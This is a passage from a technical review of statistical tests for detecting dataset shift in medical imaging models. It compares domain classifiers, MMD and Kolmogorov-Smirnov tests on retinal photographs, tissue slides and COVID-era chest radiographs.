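The batch with one changed image in ten illustrates the gain. Suppose 310 images from each set are held out, and the domain classifier recognizes all 31 changed images with certainty. It assigns 341 of the 620 images correctly, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 for the accuracy. The difference in mean logit also reflects the fact that all 31 images with a confident "incoming" score came from the incoming batch, which would happen less than once in a billion shuffles if the labels were arbitrary. Real domain classifiers are seldom so certain, so the gain is usually smaller. In experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits, Cheng and Cloninger found their statistic better than accuracy and at least competitive with several MMD tests. Koch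 and colleagues adopted it for medical images.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the logit of an image equals the logarithm of its density under the reference distribution divided by its density under the incoming one. It can therefore serve the same purpose as the witness function of MMD. Rabanser and colleagues, whose tests detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, ranked the images by logit. Many of the images that the domain classifier scored as most typical of one set were sixes. On inspection, the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, and those in the test set had a more open shape.

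Several researchers have tried to reduce the number of images that training makes unavailable for testing. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proposes cross-fitting for a related test. Cross-fitting divides the data into portions, trains a model on all but one, scores the portion left out, and repeats this for each portion, so that every image contributes to both training and testing. The procedure is valid only if training is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training image hardly changes the model. A large network trained on a few hundred radiographs may not meet that condition.

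As with a deep kernel, a hospital has to train a new domain classifier for every batch, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider highly impractical for continuous monitoring. Training is much easier if a pretrained network first reduces each image to a list of features and the domain classifier is a simple logistic regression on those features. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) applied this method to tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at the reference sites. The domain classifier's AUROC was about double its value for ordinary batches. Since guessing gives 0.5, the separation must have been close to perfect, although the diagnostic model lost accuracy at only one of the two hospitals. This was an easy case for detection because the scanner changed completely and each batch had 5,000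 images.

### Ways to shrink an image

A hospital that fixes the representation before the batch arrives can use every incoming image for the test, with none set aside for training. However, it has to choose the representation before anyone knows what kind of shift the representation will have to preserve.

Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the directions in pixel space along which a set of training images varies most, and describes each image by its coordinates along the first few. This keeps broad differences in brightness, size and position. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 components, which covered about 80% of the variance in the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The other 20% may contain meaningful differences. A small nodule or the faint texture of a new detector adds very little to the total variance of a set of radiographs, so either could lie almost entirely in the discarded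 directions.

An autoencoder keeps the information that most reduces the error of the rebuilt image, summed over all pixels. It therefore also favors large structures over small ones, though it can capture nonlinear relations between pixels that PCA cannot. An untrained autoencoder has the same layers with random weights, so it needs no training images and keeps an arbitrary mixture of local patterns. Sparse random projection is a similar but linear method. Each output number is the sum of a random subset of pixels, some with their signs reversed.

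Another option is a network pretrained on other images, often ImageNet, a large collection of labeled everyday photographs. A network trained to name the objects in these photographs keeps features that help to tell objects apart and may discard the rest. Self-supervised training uses no labels. In SimCLR, the method Roschewitz and colleagues chose, the network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. It must keep enough detail to tell individual images apart, and it tends to discard mainly what the alterations change, such as the exact cropping.

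The task classifier is also a pretrained network, and it is already running. Training for diagnosis encourages it to drop information that doesn't help with the diagnosis, which may include the patient's sex or the make of the scanner. Its inner layers keep some of this information, but its final scores keep very little. A test on those scores is an output-based test, also called black box shift detection (BBSD) because it needs only the scores.

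In 2018, Lipton, Wang and Smola gave the theoretical case for using BBSD to detect prevalence shift, in which the appearance of each disease stays the same. Suppose a model flags 86% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have the disease, the model flags 0.86 × 10% + 0.20 × 90% = 26.6% of images. If 20% have it, the model flags 33.2%. Even with a poor model, any change in prevalence changes the share of flagged images, provided the model flags diseased and healthy images at different rates. With several classes, the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for images of each true class, must be invertible. The theory does not guarantee detection of other kinds of shift.

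### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each output

After the reduction, a hospital can run MMD on all the numbers jointly or test each number separately, usually with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For a number such as a chest radiograph model's pneumonia score, the KS test compares two cumulative curves, one for the reference images and one for the incoming images. Each curve shows the share of images that score below each threshold, and the KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves. If 62% of the reference images but only 50% of the incoming ones score below 0.3, the gap at that point is 0.12.

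A model with 14 scores needs 14 tests. If the scores were independent and each test ran at the 5% level, at least one would raise a false alarm in about half of all unchanged batches. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a batch triggers an alarm only if some p-value is below 0.05/14, about 0.0036. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% no matter how the scores depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary when they are strongly correlated.

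For K outputs, m reference images and n incoming ones, the gap needed for an alarm at level α is approximately

√(½ ln(2K/α)) × √(1/m + 1/n)

| Numbers tested per image | Gap needed with 500 images a side | Gap needed with 4,000 a side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.030 |
| 14 (disease scores) | 0.112 | 0.040 |
| 32 (components) | 0.120 | 0.042 |
| 512 (autoencoder features) | 0.141 | 0.050 |
| 262,144 (pixels) | 0.180 | 0.064 |

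With the correction for multiple tests, the number of images needed grows only logarithmically with the number of tests. Detecting the same gap takes about 1.7 times as many images with 14 outputs as with one, and about 4.4 times as many with a quarter of a million pixels. Tests on raw pixels do badly mainly because most shifts hardly change the distribution of any single pixel.

When a disease becomes more common, the gap in its score equals the change in prevalence times the largest gap between the curves for diseased and healthy images. For the model that flags 86% of diseased and 20% of healthy images, the largest gap between the curves is 0.66, assuming no other threshold separates them better. The prevalence would have to change by about 17 percentage points for the true gap in the score to reach the alarm threshold with 500 images in each sample, and by about 6 points with 4,000. An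 output-based test on a few hundred radiographs will therefore usually miss a rise in pneumonia from 5% to 10%.

Separate tests also can't detect a change in how the scores vary together. If fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart began to appear in the same patients more often, while each remained as common as before, all 14 curves could stay the same. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, showed this with simulated data streams in which the relation between the measurements and a label changed but each measurement's distribution did not. The tests covered the measurements and the label together. Separate KS tests detected none of the changes in two of the five families of streams, while MMD and tests on random projections detected them in all five.

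### The 2019 benchmark on digits and photographs

Rabanser and colleagues compared these representations and tests systematically on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and later studies of medical images have built on their benchmark. The representations were raw pixels, PCA, random projection, a trained and an untrained autoencoder, and the task classifier's outputs, either as a full set of class probabilities or only as the top class. For multidimensional representations, they ran both MMD and Bonferroni-corrected KS tests. They compared top-class counts with a chi-squared test, which checks whether the classes occur in the same proportions in both sets. They also ran a C2ST with the accuracy statistic.

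The simulated shifts included random noise and rotated, displaced or enlarged images, each at several strengths. Others used adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier, or batches missing some or all images of one class. Some shifts combined altered images with a change in the mix of classes. The researchers set the affected share at 10%, 50% or 100%, repeated everything on five random splits of the data, and tested between 10 and 10,000 incoming images. They tested MMD on at most 1,000 images because of the computation it requires.

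| Representation and test | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 27% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, KS | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier, accuracy | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Top class only, chi-squared | 7% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

KS tests on the class probabilities performed best overall. They beat the best MMD test by 4 percentage points at 100 images and by 9 at 1,000. At 10,000 images, KS tests on the untrained autoencoder's features came within 2 points of them. Reducing the probabilities to the top class lowered performance by 24 points at 1,000 images, so much of the signal lay in small changes in confidence that did not change the predicted diagnosis. The domain classifier was the weakest method at 10 and 20 images and roughly level with the top-class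 test from 50 to 100, then improved as the batches grew.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. With 100 images, the winning test detected 70% of the strongest rotations and displacements but only 7% of cases with images missing from one class. For missing classes, its detection rate rose to 40% at 1,000 images and 70% at 10,000. The KS formula roughly explains the 70% rate at 10,000 images. Each class makes up about a tenth of the images, so removing all, half or a tenth of one class produces gaps of about 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 in that class's score. With ten outputs and 10,000 images in each sample, the threshold is about 0.024, so the test should detect two of the three cases.

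The choice of shifts is one reason to be careful with the ranking. Noise, rotation, adversarial changes and missing classes all tend to disturb a classifier's scores directly. The benchmark contained nothing like a change in the proportion of women among the patients, which can alter thousands of images while the diagnostic scores stay much the same. Rabanser and colleagues noted that a shift could be confined to information that a reduction discards, but expected this to be very rare unless someone designed the shift that way.

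### What later studies confirmed and revised

Pullu and colleagues, a team at the online retailer Trendyol, repeated part of the benchmark in 2026 to check their own software. For KS tests on pixels, KS tests on random projections and MMD, their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The largest differences, about 14 points, were for random projections, and one of them remains unexplained. They did not repeat the output-based test or the domain classifier, so their work supports the published results for the baselines but not for the best-performing method.

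The original averages pooled the two datasets, but the results differed between them. With 1,000 incoming images, all three tests detected every combined shift on the digits but only about 60% on the photographs. When images of one class were missing, MMD detected 60% of cases on the digits and 27% on the photographs. Full-size medical images are more varied than handwritten digits, so the photograph results are probably the better guide for a hospital.

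Newer results confirm that domain classifiers do poorly on small batches. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared tests in *LOTTERY* for cases where reference images are plentiful and incoming ones scarce. Their photographic example used adversarial images, and every test worked on the same features from a pretrained network. With 100 reference images, a C2ST with logits detected the shift 7% of the time from 4 incoming images and 46% from 14. MMD with the median heuristic, which needs no training, detected it 52% of the time from 4 images and 99% from 14. Collecting more reference images doesn't solve the domain classifier's problem, because it still has only a handful of incoming images to learn from.

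Their own method learns from the reference set alone. It computes several scores for how unusual an image is, such as its distance from its nearest reference images, and tests whether the batch's average scores differ from those of held-out reference images. It detected the shift 97% of the time from 4 incoming images. On a synthetic problem with many small clusters, with 80 incoming points and 4,000 reference points, its detection rate was 90%, while the rates for the C2ST and MMD with the median heuristic stayed near 5%. Adversarial images are a favorable case because each one can score as abnormal under the network that the attacker targeted. The method may do less well on a subgroup shift, in which every image is ordinary.

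Whether output-based or feature-based tests work better depends on the type of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues compared output-based KS tests with feature-based MMD tests on chest radiographs, mammograms and retinal photographs, repeating each simulation 200 times. Output-based tests were clearly better at detecting prevalence shift, as the theory predicts. Feature-based tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts, averaged over the datasets. But output-based tests detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among the radiographs, no more than the false-alarm rate. With 250 examinations, they detected 25% of changes in the mix of mammography scanners, while tests on features from any trained network detected at least 80%.

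The choice of network also mattered. In one radiograph collection, the test could not detect a fall in the proportion of women from 44% to 25%, even with large batches, when it used features from the task classifier's inner layer or from a network trained to classify ImageNet objects. With features from self-supervised networks, it detected an average of 85% of the sex shifts with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. A self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs was sometimes better than one trained on the same type of medical image, so a hospital may be able to use a publicly available network as it is. On mammograms, a network with random weights did worse than the other networks used for feature-based tests, whereas in 2019 MMD had worked best with an untrained autoencoder. The architectures and images differ, but an untrained autoencoder no longer looks like a safe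 default for medical images.

Because the kind of shift isn't known in advance, Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two approaches. They ran one KS test per output and one MMD test on self-supervised features, and applied a Bonferroni correction across all the p-values. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every kind of simulated shift more than 80% of the time. Its false-alarm rate was close to 5%, except on the mammograms, where the output-based tests raised somewhat too many false alarms.

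Adding the MMD test hardly affects the KS tests. With 14 outputs, the correction covers 15 tests instead of 14, and the gap needed for an alarm grows by about half a percent. The MMD test is affected more, since its p-value must now be at most 0.05/15, or about 0.0033, instead of 0.05. It therefore needs at least 299 random shuffles to be able to raise an alarm.

The combination can also help explain an alarm. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new prevalence from the task classifier's outputs, resample the reference set to match it, and test again. If the features no longer differ, they attribute the alarm to prevalence shift alone. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed, and comparing the outputs again shows whether the prevalence changed as well. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of pure prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. It can't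 tell an acquisition shift from a subgroup shift, so someone still has to find out whether the hospital has a new scanner or different patients.

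## Simulated shifts in retinal and tissue images: detection rates by sample size

The number of images a test needs depends on the shift, the kind of image and the network the test uses. Some of the most detailed figures for medical images come from one research group in Tübingen. Koch and colleagues released a preprint on retinal photographs and tissue slides in 2023, then published a second study of the retinal photographs in 2024, with much smaller training sets. The two studies seem to disagree about whether a test can detect a change in the proportion of women, mostly because they used different numbers of training images.

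### The photographs and the grading model

The photographs came from EyePACS, Inc., which had collected 186,266 of them from 44,135 patients in California. The team kept the 130,486 photographs, from 31,805 patients, that were of at least adequate quality and had a disease grade and the patient's self-reported sex and ethnicity. It divided these into 78,126 for training, 26,210 for validation and 26,150 for testing.

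The task classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (healthy) to 4. It graded 87% of the test photographs correctly, but 79% of the test set was healthy, so grading every photograph as healthy would have scored 79%. It was correct on 99% of the healthy photographs, 63% of those with grade 2 and only 4% of those with grade 3. Screening mainly aims to find disease of grade 2 or higher, which needs a referral, and the model's sensitivity for it was 0.66. Koch and colleagues say the model isn't fit for deployment, and they built it only to have something to monitor.

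Sensitivity ranged from 0.50 for Native American patients to 0.79 for Indian patients. The lower figure is uncertain because the test set had only 261 photographs of Native American patients. The published accuracy figures imply that roughly 45 of these showed disease serious enough to refer, so the true sensitivity could be from about 0.35 to 0.65. Sensitivity for White patients was 0.54. The gap between them and Indian patients is unlikely to be due to chance, since each group had a few hundred photographs showing disease.

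Some patients also had a co-morbidity, meaning another eye disease such as cataract or glaucoma. Grading accuracy for these patients was 84% instead of 87%, a drop that would take roughly 800 labelled photographs to confirm. But sensitivity was higher for them, at 0.82 compared with 0.58 for everyone else.

### How the team built each shift

In each simulation, the reference set represented the whole collection and the incoming batch came from a single group of photographs, such as those from women. A domain classifier can't distinguish incoming photographs from reference photographs in the same group, so the group's share of the reference set limits its accuracy. If that share is p and the two sets are equally large, the best possible classifier labels every photograph correctly except the reference photographs from that group, so its accuracy is 1 − p/2.

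| Incoming photographs | Share of the reference set | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Too poor to interpret | 0% | 100% |
| Asian patients only | 6% | 97% |
| Patients of African descent only | 8% | 96% |
| Patients with co-morbidities only | 10% | 95% |
| White patients only | 11% | 94% |
| Adequate quality only | 40% | 80% |
| Women only | 60% | 70% |
| Latin American patients only | 69% | 65% |

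The first row uses 7,767 photographs that people had judged unreadable. The team had excluded all of them from the reference set, so this row is not a subgroup shift.

The team tested for the shifts with a C2ST using the logit statistic, an MMD test with a deep kernel, and KS tests on the grading model's five output probabilities. False-alarm rates stayed close to 5%.

### Detection rates with 1,000 training photographs

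The table gives the 2024 detection rates after training on 1,000 photographs from each set. The columns show how many more photographs from each set the team used for the test.

| Shift | Test | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-morbidities | C2ST | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Deep kernel | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ethnicity | C2ST | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
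| | Deep kernel | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Adequate quality | C2ST | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Deep kernel | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Sex | C2ST | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| | Deep kernel | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

For quality and co-morbidity, the C2ST had clearly higher detection rates at every sample size until both tests reached 1.00. For ethnicity, however, the deep kernel had the higher rate with 500 test photographs, at 1.00 compared with 0.93. That result is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the deep kernel could not detect a shift to Latin American patients, unless the ethnicity row excludes that group. For sex, the C2ST's rates are what would be expected with no shift.

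The KS tests detected the co-morbidity shift every time with only 100 photographs, probably because a second eye disease alters the grading model's predictions. They did worse than the C2ST on most other shifts, probably mainly because picture quality and ethnicity hardly change the overall distribution of predicted grades. Koch and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to the Bonferroni correction, but the correction can't explain much. With five outputs and 500 photographs in each set, it raises the gap needed for an alarm from 0.086 to 0.103, which about 1.4 times as many photographs would offset.

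### Counting the training photographs

A clinic would need 1,100 photographs to reach the detection rate of 0.81 for the quality shift, with 1,000 used to train the C2ST and 100 to run the test. Training also requires 1,000 photographs from the reference set, but a manufacturer usually has plenty of those.

The team also varied the number of training photographs while keeping 500 from each set for the test. The C2ST needed 500 training photographs from each set, or 1,000 including the test photographs, to detect the quality and co-morbidity shifts every time. It needed 2,000 training photographs to detect a shift to Latin American patients almost every time. Even with 30,000, it detected the sex shift only 79% of the time. Including the test photographs, that is 30,500 from each set, nearly a quarter of the number in the whole collection.

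Unreadable photographs were by far the easiest to detect. With 100 training photographs and 50 test photographs from each set, the C2ST found the shift every time. The deep kernel needed about 200 test photographs.

Counting every incoming photograph, including those used for training, changes the ranking of the tests. The KS tests don't train on the batch, so they needed 100 photographs to detect the co-morbidity shift and about 50 to detect the shift toward unreadable photographs, compared with 600 and 150 for the C2ST. The C2ST was the better choice for the other shifts, but only for a hospital with enough photographs to train it.

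Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, rejected this kind of training/test split for small batches because the few images left for the test give a noisy statistic and little power. Their method trains on the whole incoming batch, repeats the training on unused reference images and compares the two outcomes.

### Why some shifts need so many more photographs

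Two things account for most of the spread: how much of the mix has changed, and how easily a network can see the difference.

Shifts to small ethnic groups were easier to detect because they replace more of the usual mix. A batch with only Asian patients replaces 94% of it, while a batch with only Latin American patients replaces 31%, because the other 69% were already Latin American. By the dilution rule, the second shift should take about nine times as many images to detect as the first if the groups differ from the rest to a similar degree. In the simulations, the C2ST and the deep kernel both detected shifts to Asian patients and to patients of African descent every time after training on 500 photographs. Share isn't the only factor, though, since a shift to White patients needed only 100 training photographs, even though White patients were more common in the reference set than either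 of those groups.

A shift is harder to detect when the difference is hard to see. Human experts, for example, can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. A domain classifier that could do so perfectly would reach 70% accuracy, and a few dozen test photographs would then be enough to detect a shift in sex. After training on 30,000 photographs, the C2ST detected this shift 79% of the time with 500 test photographs from each set. By the formula for a C2ST that uses accuracy, this corresponds to a domain classifier with about 54% accuracy. That figure is rough because the C2ST here used logits. The network had only begun to learn the difference, and adding test photographs is an inefficient way to compensate.

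### The 2023 preprint and the sex shift

In the preprint, the C2ST detected the sex shift 78% of the time with 100 test photographs, 98% with 200 and every time with 500, but in the 2024 table the rate stays near 5% at all sample sizes.

The preprint's C2ST had trained on the full training fold, which contained 46,684 photographs of women, so the "few hundred" photographs needed for the test came on top of tens of thousands for training. In the 2024 result with 30,000 training photographs, the classifier had learned something, but the test needed 500 test photographs to reach about the detection rate that the preprint's test reached with 100.

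Results for the quality shift confirm this explanation. Koch and colleagues retrained the preprint's tests on 50%, 10% and 1% of the training fold, and their results form a single sequence with the 2024 result.

| Adequate photographs in training | C2ST detection rate with 100 test photographs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 320 | 0.72 | 2023 preprint |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 2024 study |
| about 3,200 | 0.95 | 2023 preprint |
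| about 15,800 | 0.98 | 2023 preprint |
| about 31,600 | 1.00 | 2023 preprint |

Training on a hundred times as many photographs raised the detection rate only from 0.72 to 1.00, since poor picture quality is easy to learn. The first row somewhat understates how many incoming photographs a hospital would need to detect this shift fairly often. It gives a little over 400, but the preprint also used a separate validation fold to choose the final version of each network, and a hospital would have to find those photographs too.

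More training data did not help the deep kernel in the same way. On the quality shift with 100 test photographs, its detection rate was 0.14 with 1% of the training fold and 0.22 with all of it.

### Image size and network size

The comparison was uneven because the deep kernel used photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, while the C2ST used the full 512 by 512. To test the effect of this, the team also ran the C2ST on the small photographs and tried smaller networks. These are the 2024 results for the quality shift, again after 1,000 training photographs.

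| Test and network | Image width | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2ST, 50 layers | 512 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| C2ST, 18 layers | 512 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| C2ST, 50 layers | 96 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Deep kernel, 50 layers | 96 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| C2ST, 4 convolutional layers | 512 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Koch and colleagues concluded that image size was not a key reason for the deep kernel's poor results, because the C2ST still beat it on small photographs. This understates the effect of image size. With 100 test photographs, the C2ST's lead over the deep kernel was 0.66, but it shrank by 0.36 when the C2ST also used small photographs. On co-morbidities with 50 test photographs, nearly half of the lead disappeared. The C2ST is still better at equal image size, but its advantage is about half as large as in the main comparison.

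The paper also describes the sex shift as highly sensitive to image size. The 2024 figures don't show this, because the C2ST rarely detected the sex shift at either size, with rates between 0.04 and 0.08. The effect is visible in the preprint, where the fully trained C2ST detected the shift 98% of the time from 200 large photographs and 27% from 200 small ones.

Reducing the C2ST's network from 50 layers to 18 lowered its detection rate only slightly. With four convolutional layers, its detection rate fell below the deep kernel's. More data can partly make up for a small network, as the preprint's four-layer C2ST, trained on the full fold, had a detection rate of 0.49 with 100 test photographs and 1.00 with 500.

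Both the C2ST and the deep kernel used 50-layer networks on the retinal photographs, so network size doesn't explain the remaining gap between them. Koch and colleagues suspect the training task. The C2ST solves an ordinary classification problem, for which researchers know good settings from long experience. The deep kernel has to maximize an MMD estimated from small groups of images, and researchers have tuned that procedure much less.

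### Tissue slides from five hospitals

The preprint's other medical dataset was Camelyon17, a public collection of 50 slides of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. The hospitals prepare and stain tissue differently, often with visible differences in colour. The team worked with about 455,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels cut from the slides, and trained a network to decide whether a patch contained tumour. They did not train it on any patches from the test slides.

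The network classified 86% of the test patches correctly. It had trained on patches from all five hospitals, but its accuracy ranged from 75.9% at one to 92.6% at another. The hospital with the lowest accuracy supplied nearly a third of the test patches, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the cause.

The team simulated a shift by drawing the incoming batch from a single hospital and the reference set from all five. The C2ST detected every such shift very reliably, and the deep kernel did well from about 50 patches. The KS tests on the tumour model's outputs were much weaker, and their results varied widely between hospitals. Every method used the same small patches, so image size did not put the deep kernel at a disadvantage here. The methods ranked in the same order in the team's test on partly covered MNIST digits, with the C2ST first and the KS tests still weak at 500 images.

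Fifty patches is a much smaller sample than fifty patients. The collection averaged about 9,000 patches per slide and about ten slides per hospital. Patches from one slide share a stain and a patient, so a hospital that collected 50 patches from its latest slide would have one independent observation, and one unusually dark stain could trigger an alarm.

*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) supports the finding that kernel tests detect tissue shifts easily. It used an MMD test to monitor a stream of Camelyon17 patches that switched from three familiar hospitals to a new one. The test detected the switch after 52.8 patches on average, when set to allow one false alarm per 5,000 patches. This shift was easier to detect than the ones in the preprint because the reference set contained no patches from the new hospital.

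### Later evidence on the ranking of the tests

Koch and colleagues left the C2ST out of their first experiments, in 2022, because Liu and colleagues had found it weaker than the deep kernel on simpler data. In Koch and colleagues' later experiments, the C2ST did better than the deep kernel. In *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) also found that a classifier test detected more shifts than the deep kernel, except with very small samples. They used automated machine learning software to build the classifier and tested it on the 2019 benchmark's digits and photographs, with 33 shift experiments on each dataset at every sample size.

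Neither result shows how well MMD works in general. The deep kernel that did poorly on retinal photographs had to learn its features from the incoming batch, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues detected sex shifts in chest radiographs with features fixed in advance. They also assembled retinal photographs from India, France and the United States and varied the share from each source. With 250 incoming photographs, their combined procedure detected these shifts and identified their type every time. Across all their datasets, they reported needing about 500 incoming images and at most 2,000 reference images, with no training on the batch.

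These results don't directly contradict the retinal study. Sex is much easier to see on a chest radiograph than in a photograph of the retina, and photographs from three countries differ more than photographs from one Californian collection. Roschewitz and colleagues left out domain classifiers, and Koch and colleagues left out self-supervised features, so neither team compared the two strongest candidates on the same shift. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier comparison of five detectors on chest radiographs, including a learned kernel, that found MMD to be a stable default across two network architectures. For a hospital with a few hundred images, MMD on fixed features is probably the better first choice, and a C2ST becomes attractive once the hospital has thousands.

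### How the simulations differ from a hospital

Most of the simulated shifts replaced the entire batch with one subgroup. Koch and colleagues also tried weaker quality shifts by drawing low-quality photographs 5, 10 or 100 times as often as usual. The C2ST lost less power than the other tests as the shift weakened. But even the weakest version was a drastic change, because if the adequate photographs, 40% of the collection, are drawn five times as often, they make up 77% of the batch. The rise from 40% to 60% in the earlier dilution example is much milder, and the difference would be harder for the domain classifier to learn.

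The simulated change was also sudden, so every training photograph for the C2ST came from the new distribution. If a clinic replaced its cameras one at a time, the first thousand photographs would come from a mix of old and new cameras, and a test trained on them would learn less.

The team drew each batch at random from a large archive with about four photographs per patient, so 100 photographs came mostly from different patients. In a clinic, 100 consecutive photographs might come from only 25 people. Random samples from one archive also don't differ in season and staff the way two months at a clinic do, so a 5% false-alarm rate in the simulation may not hold in use.

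The team knew which shift it had created, so it could increase the training set until the test detected it. A hospital can't do that because it doesn't know whether a shift has occurred. If it trained a C2ST on 1,000 retinal photographs and the proportion of women had changed, the test would raise an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as if nothing had changed. The hospital couldn't tell whether the stream was unchanged or the test needed more training images.

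These simulations have the advantage of using real photographs and real tissue. Badea and colleagues instead altered chest radiographs by computer, for instance by blurring or darkening them. They call this a stress test and don't claim that it reproduces what happens in any hospital. Resampling real images avoids such artificial alterations, but it can only produce changes that the archive already contains. Koch and colleagues studied only one acquisition factor in the retinal photographs, picture quality. They recommend that manufacturers next try the tests on historical data from shifts that occurred in a deployed system.

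## The COVID-19 pandemic as a natural test in chest radiographs

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a large natural shift in chest radiographs. From March 2020 a new disease appeared on them, often as hazy patches in both lungs, and patients with other complaints came to hospital less often. Both changes were obvious to radiologists, so a monitoring test that missed them would be of little use. Kore and colleagues tried three versions of the MMD test on radiographs from this period at Trillium Health Partners, then simulated milder shifts with radiographs from the same hospitals.

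### The radiographs and the classifier

The team started with 527,887 chest images from January 2016 to December 2020. They removed side views, images with incomplete records or reports, and all but the last frontal image of each examination. They also removed images from all but the ten most used machines. This left 239,235 radiographs of 78,542 adults, about three per patient.

The task classifier was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, pretrained on the MIMIC-CXR collection. Kore and colleagues fine-tuned it to score 14 findings, using 10,000 Trillium radiographs from the first half of 2016. Those radiographs were almost four years old when the pandemic began.

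The three tests differed only in how they represented the images. One used features from an autoencoder trained on four other collections of chest radiographs, and another used the classifier's scores. The third normalized the features and scores separately, then joined them into one list of 526 numbers. The score-based test ran MMD on all the scores jointly, unlike the separate KS tests that did best in the 2019 benchmark.

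### Comparing one month with an earlier one

For the pandemic, Kore and colleagues sorted the radiographs by date into 30-day buckets. For each comparison, they drew 500 radiographs from one bucket as the incoming batch and 500 from an earlier bucket as the reference set. They left a 30-day gap between the two buckets to make it less likely that the same patient would appear in both sets. When a bucket held fewer than 500 radiographs, they widened it until it held enough, just as a hospital would have to wait for more patients. They then moved both buckets forward in time.

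The paper gives two batch sizes for the pandemic test. Its results section reports 4,000 images in each set for all experiments before the sample-size one, which would include the pandemic, but its methods section gives 500 for the pandemic. The 500 is almost certainly right, because the whole collection averages about 4,000 radiographs a month, so a 30-day bucket could barely supply 4,000. Kore and colleagues' published code also has a script for the pandemic that is separate from the scripts with "4000" in their names.

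Because the reference set moves, an alarm marks a transition rather than a lasting state. Suppose the stream changes overnight and stays changed, and the hospital runs the comparison every day with 30-day windows. By the dilution rule, the signal depends on the square of the difference between the proportions of changed images in the two sets.

| Days since the change | Incoming images from after the change | Reference images from after the change | MMD² as a share of its maximum |
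|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| 20 | 67% | 0% | 44% |
| 30 to 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 75 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 90 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The signal builds up slowly because the window has to fill with changed images. It disappears after three months, even though the stream never returned to its old state, so a hospital that missed the alarm in the second month would see no sign of the shift in the fourth.

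### What the test and the AUROC showed

The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed nearly constant throughout.

A larger batch would probably have shortened the delay. Suppose 500 images were just enough to raise an alarm once the whole window came from the wave. With 4,000 images in each set, the threshold for MMD² would be an eighth as high, and MMD² would reach it when about 35% of the window came from the wave. If the change was sudden, that would be around day 11 instead of day 30. Trillium had roughly 4,000 radiographs in an average month, though probably not in the spring of 2020.

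### Why the AUROC may have stayed level

COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. A radiograph with hazy patches in both lungs could count as positive for lung opacity or pneumonia, so a classifier that flagged either finding was correct. The AUROC measured how well the model ranked images on the old findings, so failing to recognize a new disease could not lower it. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) lists the arrival of a new class of disease among the changes that can make a deployed model worse, and suggests two-sample tests on the input images as a practical way to watch for such changes.

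Label errors may also have raised or lowered the measured AUROC. Pre-pandemic software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports. If radiologists began to write "typical of COVID-19" where they would once have written "pneumonia", the labels could have changed without any change in the images.

Averaging AUROC over findings also hides changes. If the AUROC for one of the 14 findings fell by 0.10 and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.007. Even without averaging, a fall in the AUROC for one finding is hard to confirm. When 25 of 500 radiographs show a finding, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.05.

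Finally, the mix of patients had changed. With fewer visits for other conditions, some findings may have become easier to rank and others harder, and these changes could have cancelled out. The Trillium data can't separate these explanations, and several may be true at once.

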